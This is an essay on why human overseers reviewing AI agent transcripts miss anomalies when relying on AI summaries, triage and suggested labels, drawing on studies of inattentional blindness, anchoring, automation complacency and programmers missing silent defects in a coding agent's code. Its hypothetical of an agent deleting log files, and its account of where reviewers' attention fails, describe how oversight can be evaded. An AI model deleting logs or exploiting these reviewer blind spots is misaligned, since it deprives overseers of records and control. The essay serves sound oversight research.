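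The finding most likely to carry over to reviewers is that people often stop at a finished answer when nothing prompts them to look further. But shorter gardening advice is a poor basis for estimating how many more anomalies a reviewer would miss as a result.

### Covering more records in the same time

The strongest case for summaries is that they let a reviewer cover more in the same time. Melumad and Yun's summary readers finished sooner, but they did not study a second topic in the time they saved. The experiments therefore compare two ways of learning one topic, while the relevant comparison for an overseer may be between an hour of reading summaries and an hour of reading transcripts.

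Return to the ten thousand transcripts, 20 of which contain an anomaly. Suppose that a transcript takes ten minutes to read and a summary takes one. In the time she needs for 200 transcripts chosen at random, the reviewer could read 2,000 summaries, also chosen at random. The number of anomalies she finds is then

found = anomalies covered × P(kept) × P(noticed | kept)

where P(kept) is the chance that the summary keeps the detail that would reveal the anomaly. As before, assume that she notices 60% of anomalies in transcripts and 40% in AI-compiled evidence.

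| What she reads | Anomalies covered | Detail kept | Share noticed | Found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 transcripts | 0.4 | 100% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 2,000 summaries that usually keep the detail | 4 | 75% | 40% | 1.2 |
| 2,000 summaries that usually drop it | 4 | 10% | 40% | 0.16 |

The reviewer would find more anomalies by reading summaries than transcripts if the summaries keep the revealing detail more than 15% of the time. This could be true even for some unanticipated anomalies. Unlike triage, reading ten times as many summaries exposes her to more of them, provided that the detail survives. But an AI system may well leave out a detail if nothing marks it as important, and she would also need time to open the transcripts behind any suspicious summaries.

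The tenfold time saving is an assumption too. The students with only ChatGPT took 17% less time than those with only web search, and the chatbot users who researched school uniforms and similar debates took longer than the search users. Those times included asking questions and, for the students, writing answers, so a short summary of a long transcript may save more. But if the saving were only 17%, the reviewer could read about 240 summaries instead of 200 transcripts. At a 40% noticing rate, she would find 0.19 anomalies on average, fewer than she would find by reading transcripts, even if the summaries kept every important detail.

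Breadth also helps when an anomaly is visible only across many records. Suppose an agent deletes a log file in one run out of 500. A single deletion may look like a slip. A reviewer who reads 200 transcripts will probably see none. A reviewer who reads 2,000 summaries could find four and begin to suspect a pattern, as long as the summaries mention the deletions.

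## The gorilla hidden in a dataset

Whether a summary mentions the deleted log files depends partly on the question the AI system had to answer about the transcripts. People can also overlook things outside the question they are working on. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) tested this on students analysing data. They invented records of body mass index (BMI) and one day's step count for 1,786 people, with men and women in separate files. A simple plot of steps against BMI shows a gorilla waving at the viewer.

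One group of students had to test three hypotheses: that men and women differed in average number of steps, that steps and BMI correlated negatively among women, and that they correlated positively among men. These students also had to say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data.

| Students' task | Found the gorilla | Missed it | Share who found it |
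|---|---|---|---|
| Three hypotheses | 5 | 14 | 26% |
| Open question | 9 | 5 | 64% |

Students given the open question were about 2.4 times as likely to find the gorilla as the other students. Yanai and Lercher describe them as almost five times more likely to find it, but that figure is the ratio of the odds (4.8, p = 0.034).

Testing the three hypotheses requires comparing two averages and calculating two correlation coefficients, which software can do without drawing a plot. Students with hypotheses very often skipped the plot, so the gorilla never appeared on their screens. In the terms used earlier, the hypotheses lowered P(shown) rather than P(noticed | shown). These students missed the gorilla even though they did the whole analysis themselves. A reviewer who sorts raw transcripts by hand against a fixed checklist could miss an anomaly for the same reason.

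Apart from the hypotheses, the groups also had different tasks. *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) quotes the full instructions, which told the first group to choose statistical tests and calculate p-values, and the second to examine the data "appropriately" and say what they noticed. The first group therefore had more work to do and less encouragement to look around, and either difference could explain part of the gap.

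With so few students, the size of the effect is also very uncertain. The counts are compatible with a true gap between the groups of about 4 to 62 percentage points. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, the psychologists Wagenmakers and Gronau calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the results are if there is an effect than if there is none. It was 5.88 assuming hypotheses could only make students miss the gorilla more often, and about 3 if hypotheses might also help students notice it. Someone who started out 50% sure of an effect should end up about 85% sure on the first assumption and 75% sure on the second. Wagenmakers and Gronau found the idea plausible but considered the evidence modest.

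### Whether the gorilla resembles a real anomaly

In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody can look at data without a hypothesis, because even a casual look depends on some expectation of what might be interesting. They also doubt that finding a gorilla is much like making a discovery. A meteorologist loses nothing by missing a gorilla-shaped cloud. Everyone also recognises a gorilla at once, whereas scientists usually need a theory to recognise something new. Felin and colleagues compare experiments of this kind to a magician's misdirection.

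In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher (2021) replied that a hypothesis is an idea someone sets out to test, and that their critics had stretched the word to cover every expectation. They had deliberately used hypotheses as a distraction to test whether hypotheses distract people. They used the gorilla only to tell who had plotted the data, and a plot can also reveal clusters, outliers and misleading trends. In *Data bias*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) answered that the alternative to a blinding hypothesis is a better hypothesis. One of them, Denis Noble, had worked on an electrical current in the heart that his colleagues named "funny". It seemed funny only because their model of heart rhythm had led them to expect something else.

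Much of this dispute is about what "hypothesis" means, a question that matters little for reviewers. Both sides accept that people need background knowledge to recognise an anomaly and that the task they are given affects what they notice. Felin and colleagues even suggest that people would presumably find the gorilla if told to look for something unusual.

A student who sees the gorilla has good reason to think that the data are fake and the three tests worthless, because real measurements would not form a waving gorilla. This weakens the objection that the gorilla is irrelevant. But Felin and colleagues are right that anyone can recognise a gorilla. An odd sequence of commands in a transcript looks odd only to someone who knows the usual sequence, so an open question would probably help less with such anomalies than it did with the gorilla.

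### Missing what is on the screen

People can plot their data and still miss what the plot shows. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while attending to something else. Boger, Most and Franconeri (2021), in *Jurassic Mark*, showed people quick series of scatterplots in which green circles occasionally formed a dinosaur. Some people judged which way the blue crosses in each plot sloped, while others only watched for anything unusual. When each plot appeared for one second, 14 of the 15 people judging the crosses missed the dinosaur, compared with 5 of the 20 watching for anything unusual. At 2.5 seconds per plot, 11 of 18 and 2 of 19 missed it.

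Boger and colleagues also asked whether people had seen a gorilla, although no plot contained one. At 2.5 seconds, five of the 19 people with the open task reported both the dinosaur and a gorilla. Two of the 18 with the narrow task of judging crosses reported the dinosaur and something else that was not there. If these extra reports count as false alarms, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.9 for the open task and 0.9 for the narrow one, and the criterion (c) was about −0.3 and 0.8. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that the narrow task made people less able to detect the dinosaur and more reluctant to report anything.

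Experts miss things in the same way. Drew and colleagues (2013) put an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule into a lung scan, and 83% of the radiologists searching the scan for nodules failed to report it. Many of them had looked directly at it, as Shin (2026) notes in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, a study of similar omissions by AI.

Doctors also miss findings that, unlike a gorilla, they have a medical reason to look for. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) cites a report that 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when their task was to rule out melanoma. In another study, of 60 patients with known lesions, neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21. Two radiologists told to look for those lesions found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. Hults and colleagues warn that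 few medical studies clearly isolate inattentional blindness, because doctors may half expect the finding they miss, or may stop searching once they have found something else.

Hults and colleagues report that across 38 articles, standard measures of cognitive ability barely predicted who would notice an unexpected object, though they predict performance on many other attention tasks. A company could therefore use such tests to hire reviewers who are better at finding the anomalies they know to look for, but the tests would be little help in choosing people who will notice unexpected ones.

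### AI models that leave out what nobody requested

The AI system that compiles the evidence can miss anomalies too. *Your AI can't see gorillas* tested ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the gorilla dataset and the open question. Both plotted the data but reported mainly averages and correlations. When they received the plot as an image, both noticed a strange pattern. Neither recognised a gorilla, but Claude reached the more useful conclusion that the data were probably artificial.

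In other tests, AI models described what they expected instead of what was there. In *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, Couch and Altman (2025) altered a well-known dataset about cars so that fuel efficiency appeared to rise with horsepower. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro plotted the altered data and described the usual decline. They did better with unfamiliar datasets containing subtler surprises, but were still unreliable. Newer models have replaced all three, so the results are better evidence that this type of error exists than of how often it happens now.

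Shin directly tested whether a narrow task makes a model omit something it could have reported. Shin wrote 64 text descriptions of radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated, dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with pressure building up around it). Four models received each case three times, each time with a different instruction: to report all clinically significant findings, to work up the nodule in detail, or to report only the nodule and mention nothing else. Two AI judges decided whether each answer mentioned the dangerous finding.

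| Model | All findings | Detailed work-up of the nodule | Only the nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

Shin also gave 24 of the cases to three larger models. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction, but it often hit its output limit, leaving only 9 usable comparisons for the work-up and 21 for the stricter instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the finding in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96%, and in 96% even when the instructions said that mentioning it would count as failure. How often a narrow task leads to the omission therefore varies widely, even among larger models.

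One objection is that the models were only following instructions. This is convincing for the strictest instruction, which forbade mentioning anything else, but less convincing for the work-up, which forbade nothing. A human radiologist who wrote up the nodule without mentioning the collapsed lung would have made a serious mistake. Shin replies that instructions also cause the omission in human experiments, where people miss the gorilla because of their assigned task. But those people often do not know the gorilla was there, whereas a model may have detected the finding and left it out. Shin's experiments do not show whether the models did this or missed the finding. Either way, a reviewer who reads only the report does not learn about it.

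The lowest rates in the table may be somewhat too low, because the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. When Shin repeated the work-up instruction three weeks later and had the judges read full answers, the two GPT-4o models mentioned the dangerous finding in 19% to 20% of cases.

In a further test on 24 cases, the four smaller models almost always mentioned the dangerous finding when they had no specific question about the nodule, and almost never when they had one. The question also cut their average answer from 1,770 characters to 189. Adding a second and third question about the nodule lengthened the answers and raised Haiku's rate of mentioning the finding from zero to 88%, but the GPT-4o models stayed at zero. A one-line verdict on each transcript might therefore leave out more than a full paragraph, at least with some models.

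### When the reviewer and the AI share a question

A narrow report can look complete. When Shin repeated the work-up instruction, the models completed the work-up in 91% of cases, including most of those in which they omitted the dangerous finding. A reader who wanted to know only about the nodule would have had her answer and no reason to look at the scan. A scanner's rubric is a similarly narrow question. If the overnight system and the reviewer of the ten thousand transcripts both check only whether agents gained access to the answers, a summary can be correct on that point and still omit a deleted log file.

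Shin describes the model and its overseer as two attention gates in series, so an anomaly has to pass both. As an invented example, suppose that an AI compiler and a reviewer each pick up 40% of unrequested anomalies when they have a narrow question and 90% when they have an open one. If the reviewer reads only the summaries, the two rates multiply:

| Compiler's question | Reviewer's question | Anomalies found |
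|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Narrow | 40% × 40% = 16% |
| Narrow | Open | 40% × 90% = 36% |
| Open | Narrow | 90% × 40% = 36% |
| Open | Open | 90% × 90% = 81% |

With a narrow compiler, even a reviewer with an open question finds 36%, slightly less than the 40% she would find by reading the same transcripts herself with a narrow question. The real figures could be higher, because a sentence in a short summary is easier to notice than a shape in a crowded plot.

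She could make up for these losses by reading more summaries in the same time, but when both questions are narrow, she needs to read two and a half times as many summaries as transcripts to notice the same number of anomalies (40% ÷ 16%). If the compiler mentioned only 8% of unrequested anomalies, as GPT-4o did with the work-up instruction, she would need to read 12.5 times as many. If it mentioned none, reading more summaries would not help. Random omissions would leave some examples of each kind of anomaly for her to find, but a compiler given the same instruction for every transcript may omit the same kind every time.

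A second review that asks a different question can catch what the first leaves out. Hults and colleagues suggest additional review by people with different expectations or goals. Shin tried a similar approach with AI, giving GPT-4o mini's narrow reports to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and telling it to flag any critical finding they had omitted. GPT-4o mini had mentioned none of the dangerous findings in 24 cases, and Claude caught them all. Claude also raised false alerts on 3 of 24 cases that had no dangerous finding. But it had the original description of each scan, which a reviewer with only the summary would not have.

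## Experts labelling interviews with and without AI suggestions

A ready-made list of labels narrows a reader's task much as a question does, because she starts with an idea of what she is likely to find. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The LLM Effect* with four experts in international policy, using hour-long interviews with people who influence AI policy in India. The experts first listed the topics in four interviews, then used an agreed list to label every paragraph of four others. A reviewer does something similar when she decides what kinds of failure her transcripts contain and then sorts the transcripts by kind.

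In the first stage, two experts worked unaided. The other two received a list of 22 topics that GPT-4 had found in the interviews, along with transcripts showing where each topic came up. The unaided experts listed 14 and 21 topics, eight of them in common, and combined them into a list of 27. The aided experts listed 14 and 12 topics and ended with a list of 12. They mostly grouped or removed GPT-4's topics and seldom added their own.

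The gap between 27 and 12 probably exaggerates the effect of GPT-4's list. The aided experts had 20 different topics between them before they settled on 12, and one of them had listed as many topics as one of the unaided experts did. One unusually thorough expert and a difference in how the two pairs preferred to combine topics could explain much of the gap.

All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4's list covered 15 of these, eight exactly and seven through broader or narrower topics. It missed civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. Choi and colleagues describe the missing topics as rare, with an average coverage of 6.7% in the first four interviews. However, civil society advocacy had 16.4%, so rarity does not fully explain the omissions. Policing and surveillance had only 6.0%, but the experts insisted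 on keeping it. This kind of omission is the most worrying for an overseer, because the topic seldom came up but still mattered. GPT-4 may also have missed more than five topics, since two of the experts who decided on the final list had worked from GPT-4's list.

### Agreement after seeing the model's labels

In the second stage, each expert labelled one transcript unaided and another with labels suggested by GPT-4. Unaided experts chose 44.0% of the labels that GPT-4 assigned (its precision), and GPT-4 assigned 57.7% of the labels that they chose (its recall). When experts saw the suggestions, precision rose to 71.4% and recall to 79.5%. Excluding the fourth expert, who was interrupted, average speed rose from 96.4 to 225 words a minute.

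The individual results vary much more. Agreement in this table is Cohen's kappa, which is 0% when two sets of labels match only as often as expected by chance and 100% when they match perfectly.

| Expert | Agreement with GPT-4, unaided | Agreement with GPT-4, aided | Words a minute, unaided | Words a minute, aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 69% | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 37% | 71% | 92 | 215 |
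| 3 | 60% | 62% | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 29% | 84% | 251 | 208 |

The third expert became almost four times as fast but agreed with GPT-4 barely more than before, while the fourth agreed far more but became slower. Including the fourth expert would cut the average gain in speed from 133% to about 64%. Some of these differences may also come from the transcripts, because no expert labelled the same transcript twice.

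Choi and colleagues attribute the increase in agreement to anchoring, the tendency for people's judgements to stay close to the first answer they see. All four experts moved towards GPT-4, which would have a 1 in 16 chance of happening if the suggestions had no effect. The paper reports a far smaller probability, but its calculation treats about 176 paragraphs in each condition as independent, even though only four people labelled them. The study also used an old model, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024. A newer model might suggest better labels, so following it would do less harm, but people might also question its suggestions less.

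The task order hints at whether the influence lasts. The first two experts labelled their unaided transcript before the aided one, and the other two labelled it afterwards. Unaided agreement with GPT-4 averaged 43% in the first pair and 44% in the second, so there is no sign that experts kept labelling like GPT-4 once its suggestions were gone. But with two people in each order, Choi and colleagues could easily have missed such an effect, and the first pair had already worked with GPT-4's topics in the earlier stage.

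### A larger experiment with online workers

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found an even larger shift towards the suggestions. For their preregistered experiment, they hired 410 online workers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, workers read 200 short quotes from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and chose which of 20 labels applied. Five people labelled each quote. Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions, either as a line of text or as highlighted options.

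| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five workers also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five workers also chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| Seconds per quote | 54 | 66 to 79 |
| Quotes with the label "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| GPT-4's score against the workers' majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The suggestions did not make workers faster, contrary to the prediction. Aided workers also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the extra seconds they took. Familiarity with the topics could explain why the policy experts got faster and these workers did not. The experts had written their own list of topics and may have been able to check a suggestion at a glance, while the workers' list was new to them.

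Workers who saw AI suggestions felt more confident and reported understanding the task better, but they did not do significantly better on the check questions. These questions had fairly obvious answers, and workers overall failed them about 12% of the time. A reviewer's confidence in AI-compiled evidence is therefore a poor guide to how well she has understood it.

The suggestions also changed how common a motive seemed. Basing decisions on data was the rarest personal motive for vaccination when people labelled unaided, but it was almost five times as common when they saw GPT-4's suggestions as text. Someone who used AI-assisted labels to count failures in transcripts could similarly misjudge which failures were common.

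The last row of the table scores how well GPT-4's labels matched the human labels. The score combines precision and recall, and 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because the human labels had moved towards them. A company that tests a scanner by asking reviewers to approve its flags would overrate the scanner in the same way. Agreement between reviewers would not reveal the problem, because reviewers who have all seen the same suggestions will agree more often.

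### Accepting suggestions that are wrong

Neither experiment shows that the aided labels were worse. Both tasks allow several reasonable answers, and a suggestion can remind a tired reader of a label she would have overlooked. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) instead used a task with correct answers. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and made some wrong.

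People rejected 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category of emissions, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in their instructions. The source table and the definitions were on the screen every time, so having the evidence was not enough when checking a figure required understanding the rules. But everyone saw AI suggestions, so the experiment does not show how many of these mistakes people would have made unaided.

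Some participants also had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, and their overall accuracy did not fall. This looks like a stricter criterion for rejecting figures rather than a loss of sensitivity, and it suggests that a long report form could discourage reviewers from reporting anomalies they noticed. People with favourable attitudes to AI accepted more of the wrong figures. Neither three wrong figures at the start nor the chance of a small bonus for accuracy made people noticeably more careful.

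### Learning what to look for while labelling

People who assign labels themselves may also learn which labels they need. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine people who build products with language models as they used EvalGen, a tool for setting up automatic checks. They were testing a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria for a good answer and wrote possible checks for each. Participants graded some answers as good or bad, and EvalGen kept the checks that best matched their grades.

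Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two participants began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Another had not considered whether the model should list "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike" until such a case came up, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for this pattern, in which people need criteria to grade answers but work out those criteria by grading.

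Adding a criterion to the scanner's rubric turns an unanticipated anomaly into an anticipated one. Suppose nobody has thought to look for the deleted log files, which appear in 20 of the 10,000 monthly transcripts. A reviewer who reads 200 random transcripts a month and notices 60% of the deletions in them has a 21% chance of noticing at least one in the first month and a 94% chance within a year. Once she has added deletions to the rubric, triage that catches 75% of them will pick out 15 of the 20 each month.

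If she instead reads 200 flagged transcripts that contain deletions no more often than a random sample would, and notices 40% of those deletions, her chances of discovery fall to 15% in a month and 85% in a year. Triage alone therefore delays the discovery but probably does not prevent it.

One participant told Shankar and colleagues that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Twenty examples would have an 88% chance of including a fault that occurs in one answer in ten, but only a 4% chance of including one that occurs in one in 500. A short reading session would therefore help a reviewer define common faults, but would help little with rare ones.

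Criteria drift is not always an improvement. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have adopted a more sensible standard or become used to the model's mistakes. One of them admitted twice to giving a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier ones. Shankar and colleagues did not test whether later grades were better. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbots' answers over two rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate.

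Suggestions can still be useful despite criteria drift. Eight of the nine participants were pleased with the criteria that EvalGen proposed, and one said they helped with writer's block. The two who graded some answers before seeing any criteria found this useful, and others wished they had done the same. *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes a procedure in which researchers read the interviews themselves before a model labels anything. Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues discussed the procedure with 25 software researchers but did not test whether it helps people notice more.

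### What people and models find separately

The policy experts were doing a form of thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages of text with codes and group the codes into broader themes. If people and models do this separately, comparing their results can show what a reader would miss by relying on the model's version.

*Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (Parkington, Teferra and colleagues, 2025) compared human researchers with two versions of GPT-4o on 99 interviews with healthcare workers who had been through a stressful virtual-reality simulation. The human analysis produced 65 detailed codes and nine themes, and GPT-4o produced 22 and six. A third of the human themes appeared in neither version's results. In a subset of 20 interviews, 44% of the passages that the researchers had selected were missed by both versions.

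The two versions also produced no new codes after 10 to 20 interviews, whereas the human list kept growing on some questions until the last interview. Researchers often take the point where new codes stop appearing as a sign that they have read enough, which would have been misleading here if the later human codes were worthwhile. Parkington and colleagues did not test whether they were, because they used the human analysis as their standard, and a longer list can mean that someone divided the same material more finely. The model also raised ethical considerations that the human codes for the same questions lacked. Using the model reduced the work from 110 hours to about 40.

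Broad themes can hide material even when the model has coded it. Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026), in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, had a small model analyse Danish interviews about family life. The model produced 10 themes, while a human analyst produced 19. Its largest theme contained 148 codes, compared with 54 for the human's. One of the model's themes, "Struggles in Education", included the code "limited access to child healthcare". Anyone who read only the theme names would have no reason to look for healthcare there. The procedure may partly explain the broad themes, because the model tried to fit each code into an existing theme before creating a new one.

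Two experts nevertheless rated the same model's codes slightly above those of three human annotators for how well they covered the text (3.40 against 3.13 out of 5), and its justifications well above theirs (3.80 against 2.73). These ratings come from only five short passages, but they show that a model can explain individual labels well while its overall grouping loses distinctions. A reviewer should therefore not take good explanations as a sign that the grouping is sound.

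Other work suggests that models do worse on material that is rare or needs more interpretation. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that AI summaries of 1,000 opinions represented minority views slightly less well than other views. The gap was larger on the question where its authors considered minority responses scarcer. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a study of research on human-robot interaction, found that a model's codes tended to paraphrase the text and that the model agreed with people less on themes than on codes.

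AI codes do better in comparisons where the judges do not know who wrote them. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) showed four experts human and AI codes for 24 passages from interviews with software engineers. The experts preferred the AI codes in 58 of 95 choices (61%), though they noted that models missed implied meanings. Most of this preference came from one expert, who chose the AI codes 20 times out of 23. The other three chose them in 38 of 72 cases (53%).

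Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer models in *Agreement Is Not Quality*. Three trained people and five models applied a list of 72 labels to about 2,500 messages that teachers had sent to an AI service. An independent expert then compared pairs of results without knowing their source. In the 515 comparisons between a person and a model where the expert had a preference, the expert chose the person's labels 51.5% of the time. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8's labels in 59% of its comparisons with people, and GPT-4o's in 40%. GPT-4o also left 41% of messages unlabelled, while people left 2%. Some of the omissions that Parkington and colleagues found may therefore be specific to GPT-4o.

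Liu and colleagues also found mistakes that the trained people shared. When only the models or only the people had applied the label "inquiry and deep questions", the expert endorsed 65% of the models' uses and 23% of the people's. For "tiered scaffolding", which means adapting support to students' levels, the expert endorsed 27% of the models' uses and 86% of the people's. Models were better at applying 12 of the labels, and people were better at 15. A reviewer who adopted the better models' labels might therefore label some kinds of record more accurately than she would alone, and others less accurately. But people had written the list of labels after reading earlier conversations, so the comparison does not show whether the models would have detected something that had no label.

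Disagreement between models could help decide which records people should read. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that agreement among experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where models disagreed, so these texts seem hard for people as well as models. Sending them to reviewers would focus human effort on ambiguous cases, but it would not catch labels that every model omits. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 32% of the labels that people assigned were missing from every model's output.

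## Programmers checking a coding agent's hidden errors

Code has clearer right answers than interview labeling does. A billing program that ignores refunds is wrong, whereas people can reasonably disagree about how to label an interview, so it is often unclear whether someone who accepts an AI's label has made a mistake. With code, experimenters can hide an error in an AI agent's work and count how many programmers find it. Older research on automation gives some reason to expect that many will miss it.

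Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the varying one. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

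A reviewer who gets summaries of the same quality every week may therefore check them less than one whose summaries vary in quality, at least if she is also doing other work.

### Which stage of the work the AI does

Automation can take over different stages of a task, from gathering and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies. The degree of automation had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after the automation failed and people had to take over.

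The meta-analysis also separately analysed six studies in which the more automated system chose actions instead of only supplying or analysing information. The correlations were stronger in these studies, at 0.68 and −0.90, but only two of the six tested a breakdown. The proposed explanation was the generation effect, in which people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation. None of the studies tested this explanation directly.

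Selecting and summarising records belong to the two less harmful stages, but AI-compiled evidence often goes further. A label such as "no further action" is a recommendation, and leaving a transcript out of the reviewer's pile amounts to deciding not to investigate it. The failures also differ from those in the studies of breakdowns, where people had to take over a task that the automation had stopped doing. A summary that omits an anomaly looks like any other summary. The aid in Skitka's flight simulator mostly just announced events, and students still missed many of those it failed to announce.

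It is also unclear how well the lumberjack effect applies to professionals. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. Crews with more automation were more aware of the situation and handled failures no worse. Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the simulated plant failed, while the automation kept working. They also think eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, but accept that their own meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings.

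The disagreement about what failed also matters for reviewers. An AI system that correctly reports a coding agent's mistake is like the automation that worked for the nuclear crews, and may well help reviewers. But the lumberjack effect is about cases where the AI system itself makes the mistake.

### Silent defects

A coding agent can carry out all four stages, leaving a programmer to judge the result. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Just over half said they inspected the lines an agent had changed, and only 20% said they logged or audited its actions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed an agent's code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

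Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested what happens when that assumption is false. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some said they deliberately skipped checks when the stakes were low, while others realised only afterwards that they had not been paying attention. One stopped checking once the AI seemed to be doing a good job, and another started checking again after an AI cited a nonexistent article.

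In the experiment that followed, 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. For each task, they asked an agent to write a function, such as one that adds up a gym member's charges and refunds. In each round, one function was correct, one had a silent defect but passed the automated checks, and one had a visible defect and failed them. A comment beside the failed checks explained what was wrong. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality.

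Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the visible failures, but give no rate. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix one, they still rated their confidence in their solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The billing task shows what finding a silent defect required. The agent's function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. But someone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance other than zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each defect:

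| What participants did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automated checks alone | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that would reveal the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Recognised the defect through a relevant test and fixed it | 26 |
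| Fixed the defect in another way, such as by reading the code | 2 |

Most failures occurred because participants didn't produce evidence that revealed the defect. They produced such evidence in 35 of 71 cases (49%), recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 (86%), and fixed it in 26 of those 30 (87%). If they had interpreted all their evidence correctly and fixed every defect it revealed, they would have fixed 37 of the 71 (52%). If they had instead produced revealing evidence every time and fixed the defect at the same rate as in those 35 cases, they would have fixed about 53 (74%).

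Opening a transcript to check one specific thing is the overseer's equivalent of a relevant test. Asking the AI system that wrote the summary whether it missed anything is more like the generic checks. The programmers could also run the defective code themselves, unlike a reviewer who has only summaries.

### The second round

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Between rounds they saw the results of their first three solutions, which showed many of them that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. They added checks of their own about equally often in both rounds, for about 92% and 91% of silent defects. But the share of defects for which they tested a relevant risk rose from 50% to 63%, and the share they recognised through such tests rose from 31% to 54%. Practice could explain some of the improvement. Average confidence hardly changed,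 falling from 4.17 to 4.09.

The improvement also may not mean that people got better at telling good code from bad. One participant said that the results made them suspect a trap, and someone who suspects a trap may start changing code that was fine. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often participants did this, so we know the hit rate but not the false-alarm rate.

A single visible failure seemed to have a much weaker effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed about 39%, so if alertness had simply faded, the rate should have fallen back to about that level. The 9% figure comes from six people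 and may be mostly chance.

### Signs of a good check

More experienced programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Knowing Python seems to have helped people judge the agent's work, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. Spending longer did not always lead to a fix. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on a class timetable task in which the agent wrongly merged back-to-back classes, but only one of 12 fixed the error. They spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the billing task, and nine of 12 fixed the defect.

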